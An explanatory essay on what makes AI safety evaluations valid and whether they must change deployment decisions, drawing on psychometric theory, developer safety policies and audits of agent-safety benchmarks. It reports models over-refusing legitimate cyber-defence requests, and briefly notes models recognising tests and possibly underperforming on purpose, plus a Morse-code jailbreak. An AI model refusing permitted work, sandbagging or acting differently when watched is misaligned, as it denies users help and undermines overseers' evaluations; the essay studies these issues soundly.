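# Must an AI safety evaluation change deployment decisions to be valid?

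## What safety evaluations are for, and what it means to call one valid

An AI safety evaluation is a structured test of an AI model for a dangerous capability, such as skill at breaking into computer systems, or a harmful tendency, such as lying to users. Developers test their own models, and government institutes and outside organisations test them too. Testers typically give the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* explains. The results inform a deployment decision, the choice to release a model, withhold it, limit who may use it, or add safeguards. People can agree on every fact about a test and still disagree about whether it is valid, because "valid" has several meanings and only some of them involve the deployment decision.

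### Capabilities and tendencies

A capability test measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to draw the ability out, so testers try to act like a determined attacker. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, describes testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, at its most capable settings, with the best available scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps). Even then, OpenAI treats any single result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since users may later find better ways to draw it out.

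A test of tendency, or "propensity" in the research literature, measures what a model does when it could behave well or badly: whether it complies with a harmful request, deceives someone, or goes beyond the task it was given. Testers want to examine the model as people will use it, including its refusals. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that both kinds of test are necessary because capabilities determine what hazards a system could pose, while propensities affect how likely those hazards are to cause harm. Its example is a system that consistently gave bomb-building instructions when users asked in Morse code, which people discovered only after release. The system already had the knowledge before release, and a test of refusals in plain English could easily have missed the problem.

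Tests of tendency are also vulnerable to evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, because the model may then behave differently. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) finds that models now distinguish test settings from real use more often. It warns that dangerous capabilities could go undetected as a result, so capability tests are vulnerable too.

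### From test to threshold to action

Most large developers have published policies that link test results to decisions. These policies usually set a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer has said in advance that it will take stronger measures. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found capability thresholds in nine of them. It also found conditions for halting deployment in nine, though the two groups of nine differ slightly.

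In biology, for example, OpenAI sets its "High" threshold at a model that gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. The threshold is based on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's success at a harmful task over the tools that person already has. Uplift is hard to measure directly, so OpenAI first runs automated tests that approximate it. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score the company picks beforehand as a sign that the model may have reached High. A Safety Advisory Group of company leaders reviews the results and can decide whether the model has reached High or ask for deeper work, such as laboratory studies or probing by human experts. The group uses holistic judgement rather than relying on the score alone. If it finds that the model has reached High, OpenAI's policy bars release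 until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and the company's leadership makes the final decision.

Whether a score correctly shows that a model has crossed a threshold depends on how well the test measures. The company's response then depends on what it has promised to do at that threshold and whether it keeps the promise. A test can therefore measure very well and still have no effect on what the company does.

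Both links can change. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting its policy. By November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model had to pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to use by employees to outside release. Test results therefore now bear on decisions made well before outside release.

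Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a threshold for novice weapons-making much like OpenAI's, but ties evaluation scores to it less closely. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail beforehand which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold, and recommends that developers instead make a strong overall argument for safety. Its assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 suggests why. Anthropic (2026) judged that the model had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

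Developers also often act because a test failed to rule out danger, even if it didn't find any, so an inconclusive test can have the same consequences as an alarming one. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model.

### A hundred questions about biology

An invented case helps separate the different senses of "valid". A developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it with or without biosecurity safeguards: filters that block dangerous requests, identity checks for researchers who need an exemption, and staff who watch for misuse. The safeguards are expensive and turn away some legitimate biologists. Releasing the model without them is cheaper and makes it more useful to customers, but is far more dangerous if the model can guide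 a novice through making a pathogen. To inform the decision, the developer has a test of 100 biology questions. It has decided in advance to treat a score of 70 or more as a sign that the model may have crossed the developer's threshold.

The developer wants to know about the model's ability to help a novice do harm. That ability is the construct, the property that a test is meant to measure but cannot observe directly. The test can be good or bad in five ways.

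Reliability is the degree to which repeated or parallel measurements agree. If the model scores 74 today, 73 tomorrow and 75 on a matching set of new questions, the test is reliable. A test whose single runs swung between 60 and 85 could fail only on reliability if the developer relied on the average of many runs, and that average still tracked the ability, forecast misuse and guided the decision. But one run of such a noisy test is a poor guide to anything, so reliability is not fully independent of these other qualities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations go wrong, treats reliability as necessary but insufficient because a benchmark can give the same score every time and still miss much of what it is supposed to cover.

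Construct validity is the degree to which the score reflects the construct rather than something else, which might be recall of textbook facts or memory of the questions from training. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) gives a parallel from automated driving, where a company may report its crashes with perfect accuracy without having measured whether its cars drive safely under given conditions. Likewise, 74 is an accurate count of correct answers, but researchers would have to investigate separately whether it also measures help to novices. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) has a scoring rubric that covers a precise definition of the construct, agreement with other measures of it, separation from neighbouring constructs, and tests of rival explanations such as memorisation. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026)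 examined one rival explanation, that safety benchmarks merely measure general ability, and found that models from different organisations with similar capability scores differed in their safety scores. If the biology test measured only textbook recall, it would lack construct validity, but it could keep its other virtues as long as models with better recall also happened to be better at coaching novices.

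Predictive accuracy is how well a score forecasts a later outcome measured independently of the test. For the biology test, the outcome might be the number of serious misuse attempts that the model assists in its first year. Developers can check their forecasts when the behaviour is common enough to count. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, compared forecasts made by simulating ordinary use with the rates of misbehaviour after release. The simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of 13 categories of misbehaviour that changed a lot, compared with 7 of 13 for a set of deliberately challenging prompts. Biological attacks are too rare for this kind of check. The biology test could predict misuse poorly and still be otherwise sound if the model could help a novice, as its score implied, but almost nobody with bad intentions tried to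 use it.

A test is decision-relevant if at least one possible result would alter what a given decision-maker should do. This depends on the decision-maker as well as the test, because it depends on what the decision-maker already believes and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the developer's experts are already so worried that the safeguards would be worth using even after a score of 20. Then no score should change the choice, however well the questions measure the ability. The developer's managers might still be reassured by a score of 20 and drop the safeguards, in which case the test would have changed a decision that it should not have changed.

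Demonstrated decision impact is evidence that a test's results changed a decision from what the decision-maker would have chosen without the test. It is hard to establish what they would have chosen. If the model scores 74 and the developer then adds the safeguards, the score may seem to have prompted the decision, but the developer may have planned to add them anyway. A test could be reliable, accurate and relevant to the choice and still lack demonstrated impact, only because nobody recorded the plan before the score came in.

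### Three claims in one sentence

The claim that a safety evaluation must change deployment decisions to be valid can mean at least three things, which people often conflate.

On the strongest reading, called here the definitional claim, changing decisions is part of what "valid" means. A test that has never changed a decision would then be invalid, even if it measures exactly what its makers intended. The biology test could lose its validity because the developer's managers had made up their minds, even if its questions stayed the same.

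A different claim, about prudence, is that nobody should rely on a test until someone has shown that its results change decisions, preferably for the better. Someone can hold this reliance claim and still grant that the test measures well, since good measurements often go unused or mislead the people who use them. Taken strictly, though, the claim would rule out relying on any new test, because evidence of a test's impact can only come from using it. A defender would have to allow trial runs or evidence from similar tests.

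The cost claim is the more modest view that a test must affect decisions to justify the money, expert time and delay it involves. It implies nothing about whether the test is accurate or whether people should believe its results. It also leaves open whether the effect must be demonstrated or only reasonably expected, and whether other benefits count, such as warning governments about a trend.

These claims need different kinds of support. The definitional claim depends on how fields that measure things use the word "valid" and on what would be lost by changing its meaning. The reliance claim needs evidence about what happens when people act on test results, and the cost claim needs estimates of probabilities and prices. Someone can consistently accept the cost claim and reject the other two, but an argument that supports only the cost claim can be mistaken for a case for all three.

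### Four views, and why the choice matters

There are four competing views of what makes a safety evaluation valid. The first is that validity depends only on whether the score reflects the property it is meant to measure. The second is that a score is valid only for a stated use, so a score of 74 might justify ordering more tests but not releasing the model. The third requires the score to predict what happens after release. The fourth and most demanding requires evidence that using the test changes decisions and improves outcomes, similar to what medicine calls clinical utility.

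The choice affects which tests get money and time, and both are short. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology capabilities, had agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate the Astra model before its public release but received four. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Someone who cares mainly about measurement would spend the limited time on the qualities that Mayne asks for in *AI Safety Researchers Should Care About Eval Quality*, including suitable control conditions and a carefully defined concept. Someone who cares about prediction would save money to follow the model after release. Someone who takes the most demanding view would prioritize recording what the developer planned to do before it saw any results.

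Publication standards would also depend on whether validity belongs to a score or to its use. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends that authors state how they intend a score to be interpreted and used in decisions before they treat a difference between scores as a real difference in ability. This recommendation fits the view that validity belongs to a use, and it would be odd if a score were valid or invalid in itself.

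Legal requirements currently focus on thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess their thresholds for catastrophic risk. The European Union's Code of Practice commits its signatories to measurable risk tiers. OpenAI (2026) has published a separate governance framework explaining how its practices align with both. A legislator who thought an evaluation had to affect decisions to be valid would probably want more, such as a record of how each result affected the release. Leicht, in *The AI Eval Political Economy*, argues that evaluations will stay in "a weird spot between burden and boost" until policy makes them depend less on developers' voluntary decisions.

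The choice also affects what developers stop doing. In its 2025 revision, OpenAI removed the "low" and "medium" risk levels from its framework because they had played no part in its operations. It did not claim that the measurements were poor. Removing the levels made sense if tests exist to trigger safeguards, but if a sound measurement is worth having for its own sake, the change discarded a useful public record of how close each model was coming to High.

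## The view that validity depends only on what the score measures

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004), a psychology paper, gives the clearest statement of the view that validity depends only on what a score measures. It sets two conditions for a test to be a valid measure of an attribute: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores. This is a realist account, meaning that the attribute exists whether or not anybody tests for it.

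### A thermometer that nobody reads

When air temperature rises, the liquid in a glass thermometer expands and the column climbs. A thermometer left in an abandoned house is still valid because its column still follows the temperature, even though nobody reads it or uses it to adjust the heating. It would become invalid only if that causal link broke, for instance if the glass cracked and the liquid leaked out. A dial jammed at 12 degrees in an occupied house is invalid because it measures nothing, even though the residents see it every morning and turn up the heating.

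Likewise, if the developer's managers have already decided to add safeguards, that does not change the link between the model's ability and its score on the biology test. On this account, the definitional claim is false because neither condition involves a decision, but the reliance and cost claims could still be true.

The causal condition requires more than correlation. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Shoe size still doesn't measure vocabulary, because teaching a child new words doesn't change their shoe size. AI testing is prone to the same confusion because larger models tend to do better at almost everything. Scores on a history quiz might rank models fairly accurately by their ability to help with pathogens without measuring that ability.

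The existence condition can fail too. McCullough (2017), in *The Concept of Validity is Much, Much Simpler Than You Think*, applies the two conditions to measuring devices and finds some that plainly meet both, some where the trait exists but may not cause the reading, and some where the trait itself is in doubt. AI tests seem to cover the same range. A model's skill at finding planted software flaws surely exists, and it probably affects the score on a test made of planted flaws. The ability to help a novice also exists, but it may not determine a multiple-choice score. It is much less clear that "safety" is a single property of a model.

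Averaging several safety benchmarks doesn't show that they measure a single property. Borsboom (2006) criticised a similar step in personality research, where psychologists computed summary scores from many test scores and then treated the summaries as causes of people's behaviour. A total is trivially determined by its items, and computing it gives no reason to think they share a single cause. A developer who averages ten benchmarks into a safety score needs separate evidence that one property affects all ten.

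Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* that a measurement model for differences between people doesn't support causal conclusions about any one person unless it also represents what happens within that person. By analogy, a benchmark might correctly rank twenty finished models by hacking skill but fail to detect the growth of that skill in one model during training. A developer who wants to track that growth should test the one model repeatedly as it trains.

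### Meaning from a network of expected relations

The realists were arguing against an older approach, which Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out in their 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*. Psychologists could already check a typing test against how well people typed at work, but no single outcome could serve as the correct answer for a test of anxiety. Cronbach and Meehl proposed that a construct gets its meaning from a theory, which is a network of expected relations between the construct, other constructs and, at some points, things people can observe. Researchers validate a test by checking whether its scores behave as the theory predicts. When a prediction fails, the test, the theory or the experiment may be wrong, and researchers have to do more studies to find out which.

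A network for the biology test might start with the expectation that models with more of the ability give better advice when an experiment goes wrong. Novices who work with those models should also complete more steps in a supervised laboratory. Further training on biology papers should raise the score, but shuffling the answer options should not change it. If shuffling moves the score by 15 points, the developer has reason to suspect that something other than biological ability affects the score.

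No decision about release appears in this network either, so both approaches count as versions of the measurement view. They differ on what evidence validation requires. Borsboom and colleagues argue that validation research should study how the attribute affects the score rather than how the attribute relates to other attributes. This is hard to do with people but easier with AI models, at least in principle, because a developer can train one copy of a model on pathogen research, keep an otherwise identical copy without that training, and compare their scores.

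### Convergent and discriminant evidence

In practice most researchers still look at correlations. They often use a design that Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske published in 1959, which measures several concepts, each with the same set of methods. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) explain in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that tests of the same concept should correlate strongly even when their methods differ (convergent evidence), while tests of different concepts should correlate less strongly (discriminant evidence).

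Suppose thirty models take four tests, two of biology and two of hacking, with one multiple-choice test and one practical task for each subject. A correlation of 1 means that two tests rank the models identically, and 0 means that the rankings are unrelated. The invented results are:

| | Biology, multiple choice | Biology, practical | Hacking, multiple choice | Hacking, practical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
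| Biology, multiple choice | 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Biology, practical | 0.75 | 1 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Hacking, multiple choice | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.70 |
| Hacking, practical | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.70 | 1 |

The two biology tests agree at 0.75 and the two hacking tests at 0.70, although each pair uses different methods. Across subjects, the highest figure is 0.40, between the two multiple-choice tests. This is a little higher than the figures for pairs that share neither subject nor method, so being good at multiple-choice questions probably helps somewhat. If the 0.75 and the 0.40 were swapped, the multiple-choice biology test would agree better with the multiple-choice hacking test than with the practical biology test, and the developer should suspect that it mostly measures skill at multiple-choice questions.

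Actual benchmarks often look more like the swapped table. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety. Benchmarks of the same safety concept often ranked the models differently. Among capability benchmarks, those for "reasoning" often agreed with those for "knowledge" as closely as benchmarks within each group agreed with one another. One scoring of BBQ, a benchmark for social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks, and developers often report it as their only measure of bias.

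Low agreement between two benchmarks doesn't prove that either is invalid. Desai and colleagues point out that the two may define the same word in different but legitimate ways, and that almost no validated benchmarks exist to compare them with. A realist would add that high agreement proves little, since two tests can share a flaw.

### What benchmark makers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest review of current practice. The team searched the proceedings of six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers read 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models. Of these articles, 53.4% gave some evidence of construct validity. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot easily tell real differences between models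 from noise.

Most articles (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". Researchers often chose questions for convenience. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses problems from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The exam's writers picked numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so the score is a poor guide to how well a model handles large numbers, which language models struggle with.

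These figures describe evidence for validity, which the realist account distinguishes from validity itself. On that account, a thermometer can be valid before anyone checks it. Likewise, some of the 46.6% of benchmarks without reported evidence may measure exactly what they should, but nobody can tell which ones. The review also covers academic benchmarks of all kinds, so its figures may not hold for developers' private tests for dangerous capabilities, which could be better or worse.

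### An audit of four agent-safety benchmarks

*Safety, or Just Capability?*, published in July 2026, looked much more closely at a few safety tests for AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. R-Judge has a model label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions planted in the material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The researchers ran the benchmarks' official code on up to 22 models from nine organisations. They also gave the models two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and GPQA, to see how far the safety scores just reflected that knowledge.

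The overlap with general knowledge depended heavily on how the researchers scored the answers. On R-Judge, a score that averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with MMLU. When the researchers rescored the same answers, counting only how often a model recognised safe records as safe, the correlation fell to 0.16. On the realist account, validity must therefore belong to the whole procedure, including the scoring rule, because a different rule can change which attribute affects the score.

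R-Judge's headline score shows how badly a scoring rule can go wrong. It is called F1, and it combines precision, the share of a model's "unsafe" labels that are correct, with recall, the share of unsafe records that the model catches:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that ignored the records and always answered "unsafe" would catch every unsafe record, so its recall would be 1. Its labels would be correct 52.7% of the time, so its precision would be 0.527. Its score would be 2(0.527)/(1.527) = 0.69. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored lower, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree. If 90% of the records had been unsafe, the same program would have scored 0.95.

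The program cannot tell unsafe records from safe ones, so no such ability can have caused its F1 score of 0.69. Labelling every record unsafe earns this score because F1 gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. Averaging the program's accuracy on unsafe records (100%) and safe records (0%) gives 0.5, the same as guessing.

The audit also compared the safety scores with results from outside the four benchmarks, adjusting for general knowledge. None of the scores correlated significantly with success at ordinary customer-service tasks. This would be discriminant evidence, because a safety score should not just measure competence, but the test was weak. With about 20 models, it had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true correlation was around 0.62 or higher. A comparison with models' willingness to blackmail or leak secrets in fictional scenarios had even less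 power, about 35%.

The only strong correlation was between AgentHarm and a test of whether models resist "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around their safeguards. It was 0.72, with a plausible range from 0.17 to 0.97. Both tests score compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is convergent evidence for that narrow property but little evidence about safety in general. A small sample had already misled the researchers once. With seven models, they saw an apparent trade-off between AgentHarm and R-Judge, a correlation of −0.64, but with 18 models the correlation was 0.02.

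### When raters agree

Many agent tests need a person or another AI model to judge whether an answer was good, which adds another source of variation to the score. If two judges mark the same answers differently, part of the score depends on who did the marking. Raw agreement can hide this problem, because two judges who each call 90% of answers safe at random will agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore use statistics that subtract the agreement expected by chance.

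Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 reported no such statistic. Caban and three language models coded the papers, and their own chance-corrected agreement was high, at 0.834, where 1 is perfect. However, Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of failure, so 26 out of 55 is not an estimate for the whole field. A missing statistic can also be harmless, for example when a fixed rule checks whether a file exists, because there are no judges who could disagree.

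High agreement among judges can also mislead. Caban gives the example of a test in which a language model plays the customer, and plays some groups of customers badly. Judges could agree perfectly about the resulting conversations even though the conversations misrepresent those customers. Caban also recounts a study of ten agent benchmarks in which agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks, a problem that careful judges would not have fixed.

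### Failed tasks and claims of absence

The problems described so far can raise or lower a score. Tests of dangerous capabilities have another problem that mainly lowers scores, because a model can fail a task for many reasons besides lacking the ability. It may refuse, misread a clumsy prompt, lack a tool that a real attacker would have, or run out of time. Elicitation means removing these obstacles so that the score depends on the ability.

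Suppose the biology model scores 58 with a plain prompt and 66 with good tools and a better prompt. Let A be its ability, meaning the best score that any method open to a determined user could produce. The testers have tried only some of those methods, so they know that A is at least 66, provided the model had not seen the questions before and did not get lucky. To conclude that A is below the developer's threshold of 70, they must also assume that no untried method would add four points or more, even though their last round of improvements added eight.

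A claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability therefore always rests partly on a judgement that testers tried hard enough to elicit it, however good the questions are. Testers can support that judgement by showing that several more rounds of serious effort barely raised the score, or by leaving a wide margin between the best score and the threshold.

Refusals are the easiest obstacle to see. FAR.AI's *Mind the Mitigation Gap* describes tests in which OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. When the researchers rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with fewer than 15%. Someone who saw only the second set of results might conclude that o1 knew far less chemistry than GPT-4o. In AgentHarm, inability can instead look like refusal, because a model that attempts a harmful task and fails gets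 credit for safety. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, had the best AgentHarm score of the 18 models in the July audit's main comparison, perhaps partly because it was unable to complete some of the tasks.

The same doubt applies to human trials. Thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of its biology trials of Claude Mythos 5.2, in which no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic attributed the teams' serious operational problems at least partly to the tools and product rather than to the model's capability, so better tools might have produced better reports. A model may also underperform deliberately. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic raises this possibility in its 2026 risk report.

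Tests of tendency can support a somewhat stronger claim that a behaviour is absent, if testers can sample the situations they care about. If a model misbehaves in none of 300 situations drawn at random from a defined set, its rate of misbehaviour across that set is probably below 1%. But this result covers only that set. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every environment it might encounter, and that how well results carry over to unfamiliar situations is still a central research question.

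### Why a refusal rate is a poor measure of safety

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) offers advice on designing tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the only tests it calls "safety evals". According to the post, when Anthropic calls a model safer than its predecessor, it means that the model scored better on a set of tests that somebody built. Much of the advice is about choosing a score that tracks the property the test is meant to measure.

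Anthropic's main example of a score that doesn't measure what it is meant to is the refusal rate. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that a model that refuses every question about suicide would do very well on a test that counts refusals. Yet a suicidal person may need an empathetic answer and directions to human help. According to Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic regards turning away someone in crisis as a failure in its own right. Always refusing is much like always answering "unsafe" on R-Judge, and Anthropic proposes a similar remedy, which is to count the harmless requests a model rejects as well as the harmful ones it accepts.

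A benchmark that counts every refusal as a success would have rewarded the models studied in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) for refusing legitimate requests. Campbell's team at Scale analysed 2,390 exchanges from a competition in which students defend computer networks against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them overall and 43.8% of those about system hardening, the routine work of making a computer harder to attack. Refusals depended partly on vocabulary. They were 2.72 times as likely when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even when the students had explained that they were defending.

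Anthropic also recommends judging whole conversations. In one of its examples, a user gradually presents a romance scam as an attempt to help a widowed relative find a partner with money. Each question looks innocent, so a model tested on single questions would pass every time. Under Anthropic's approach, the model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

### True scores and useful ones

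A refusal rate is a good measure of how often a model refuses, but it is a problem to treat it as a measure of safety. In *What Did We Actually Measure?*, an essay on AI evaluations, the biochemist Batalis (2026) distinguishes a valid result from the broader claim that people want to make from it. A Western blot, a laboratory method that detects a particular protein, may correctly show less of the protein in treated cells without showing that the treatment stopped the cells from producing it, because they might be breaking it down faster. Likewise, a model's success at spotting errors inserted into published laboratory protocols does not show that it can help someone whose experiment has failed.

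This distinction leads to the main objection to the realist account, which is that almost every test measures something. If the biology test turns out to have nothing to do with helping novices, its makers can rename it a test of textbook recall and call it valid again. The score of 74 is then an accurate measure of recall, but it may not support any inference the developer cares about. Critics conclude that validity in this sense is too easy to establish, and that a useful notion of validity has to cover what people do with the score.

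A realist can reply that validity is always validity for a named attribute, so a developer who renames the test "textbook recall" can no longer use the score alone to support claims about novices. Whether recall matters for the release decision is then a question about biology and novices, which no change to the 100 questions will answer. Reserving "invalid" for questions that fail to measure the ability also makes problems easier to fix. If the word could also mean that managers ignore the results, a developer told that a test is invalid would not know whether to rewrite the questions or talk to the managers.

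The reply seems right about the definition of validity. It is less useful to a developer who has a score of 74 and must choose safeguards before a release date. The developer needs to justify every step from the score to that choice, and the realist covers only the first, which is establishing what the score measures. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, whose ideas now dominate educational and psychological testing, defined validity to include the justification of all the steps.

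## The view that validity belongs to a stated use of the score

Most specialists in educational and psychological testing think that validity belongs to a use of a score. Their shared position appears in the 2014 edition of *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, from the American Educational Research Association, the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education. These associations define validity as the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of test scores for a proposed use. People therefore validate the interpretation, not the test itself, and the associations consider it incorrect to speak of "the validity of the test" without saying what the scores are for. Drug regulators similarly accept a laboratory measure only for a stated "context of use".

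A school might use one mathematics test to place students in courses, award diplomas and advise universities. When it places a student in a course, it assumes that the student will benefit from it. When it awards a diploma, it assumes that the student has mastered the curriculum, and when it advises a university, that the student is likely to succeed there. Evidence for one of these assumptions may not support the others. The biology test also needs different evidence for different uses. A developer that orders laboratory studies because a model scored 74 assumes only that such models deserve a closer look. Releasing a model without safeguards because it scored 58 requires much stronger evidence, since the developer is then assuming that a model with that score could not guide a novice.

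The intended use also determines how good the measurement has to be, though a realist might object that all of this concerns what people do after measuring. A thermometer accurate to within one degree is fine for choosing a coat but poor for detecting a mild fever. Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, points out that a test for placing students needs extra precision near the passing score, while a test for comparing school systems needs broad coverage. For the biology test, precision near 70 would require many questions that models just above the threshold usually get right and models just below it usually get wrong.

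Even on this view, the associations treat evidence of validity as necessary to justify using a test but not as enough to decide whether to give it, which also requires weighing costs and benefits. Shepard agrees that the price of a test is not part of its validity. A test may need to affect decisions to justify its cost, but that doesn't make affecting decisions a requirement for validity.

### Messick and the dispute over consequences

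In 1989, the psychologist Samuel Messick defined validity more broadly, as an overall judgement of how well evidence and theory support both the inferences and the actions that people base on test scores. His inclusion of actions started a long dispute, because it is hard to judge whether an action is appropriate without looking at its consequences.

Shepard defends including consequences, arguing that Messick only drew attention to something that had always followed from caring about how scores are used. Part of her historical evidence is *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to choose employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black workers, and the company had no evidence that the scores were related to job performance. Even if the tests measured intelligence perfectly, the company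 had not shown that they measured fitness for the job.

A National Research Council panel that Messick helped lead went further in 1982. Schools were using IQ tests to place children in separate special-education classes, where minority children and boys were overrepresented. The schools argued that these children would learn more there than in ordinary classrooms. The panel reviewed research showing that teaching in the separate classes was poor and that the labels did harm. As Shepard recounts, this meant that no test could be valid for making these placements if the placements didn't work, however accurately it measured anything. By the same reasoning, if the developer's biosecurity safeguards fail to stop novices, the biology test is not valid for deciding when to add them.

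James Popham, a specialist in educational testing, disagreed in his 1997 paper *Consequential Validity: Right Concern—Wrong Concept*. He agreed that people should study the consequences of testing but wanted to keep them out of the definition of validity.

In *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, Cizek develops this position by separating what a score means from whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. He borrows the example of a man with a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test for signs of prostate cancer. Whether the reading accurately indicates cancer is a separate question from whether the treatment that follows does him any good. Cizek would call the answer to the first question "validity" and the answer to the second "justification". Evidence for meaning includes the test's content and its correlations with other measures, while evidence for use includes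 consequences, costs, fairness and the alternatives to testing. He argues that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in the other. An exam that matches the biology curriculum perfectly may still be a bad basis for withholding diplomas, and evidence that the exam keeps students in school does not show that it matches the curriculum.

Cizek makes an exception for consequences that expose a flaw in the measurement, which he counts as evidence about what the score means. In an experiment on packing golf balls, men were slower than women because the assembly line was so close that men's longer arms got in the way. The men's higher failure rate was a consequence of the test, but it also showed that the score depended partly on arm length.

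He also complains that nobody has produced the single integrated judgement that Messick's definition requires. Shepard answers that such a judgement comes from years of research by many people, as it did for the use of the SAT in college admissions, and that critics are wrong to look for it in one publication.

Much of the dispute is about the word "valid". Cizek wants people to study the consequences of using a test, and Shepard wants them to check what the scores mean, so a careful developer would collect nearly the same evidence under either definition. Shepard has a good reason to keep the broad sense, because courts and the public take "valid" to mean "adequate for its purpose". A developer who told a regulator that its biology test was valid, meaning only that the score reflected some ability, would mislead the regulator. But Cizek's separation of what a score means from the consequences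 of using it suits how AI companies divide the work. Outside testers can study what a score means, but often only the developer knows what its safeguards cost and how many legitimate biologists they turn away.

### Whether an ignored test is invalid

Popham and Cizek would not say that ignoring a test makes it invalid, since what managers do with a score doesn't change its meaning. Most of their opponents wouldn't either. The associations' definition refers to a *proposed* use, and the evidence for adding safeguards at a score of 70 can be excellent even if no manager ever opens the results. When Shepard criticises theories on which test results "will sit on a shelf and not be used", she is objecting to definitions of validity that leave out use, not to tests that go unread.

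O'Leary, Hattie and Griffin come closest to the opposing view in *Actual Interpretations and Use of Scores as Aspects of Validity*. They want validity to cover how people actually interpret and use scores, because there is evidence that users often misunderstand them. If the managers took a score of 74 to mean that the model was 74% safe, O'Leary and colleagues would have grounds to call that a validity problem. Saying the same about managers who understood the score and disregarded it would go a step further than their argument.

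Someone who shares Shepard's view could take that step for one particular claim. Suppose the developer tells the public that its testing programme makes releases safer. This claim about the effects of testing is false if managers always ignore the results. But ignoring the results would not be evidence against other interpretations of the score, such as reading a 74 as a sign of dangerous ability. So even a broad account of validity supports only a small part of the definitional claim, the part that applies when someone has promised that testing will improve decisions.

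### Kane's method, applied to the biology test

Kane's *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* gives a procedure for applying this view. People who want to use a score write out their argument from the test responses to the conclusion, including every inference and its assumptions. They then assess whether the argument is complete and its assumptions are plausible.

One of Kane's examples, which Shepard retells, is an algebra test that colleges use to place students in either calculus or a remedial algebra course. The argument for the test assumes that calculus requires algebra, that the test covers the right skills, and that the remedial course teaches them. It also assumes, less obviously, that students with high scores wouldn't benefit from the remedial course too. If everyone did better in calculus after taking the remedial course, the college could put everyone in it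 and drop the test.

Kane's arguments typically contain four inferences: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and decision. In the biology case, scoring is the inference from the model's answers to the number 74. It assumes that the answer key is correct, the marking software recognises right answers, and the model was trying. To check these assumptions, the developer could ask biologists to answer a sample of the questions without seeing the key and ask staff to read some of the model's full responses. If the software had marked six refusals as wrong answers, the model might have known enough to score 80.

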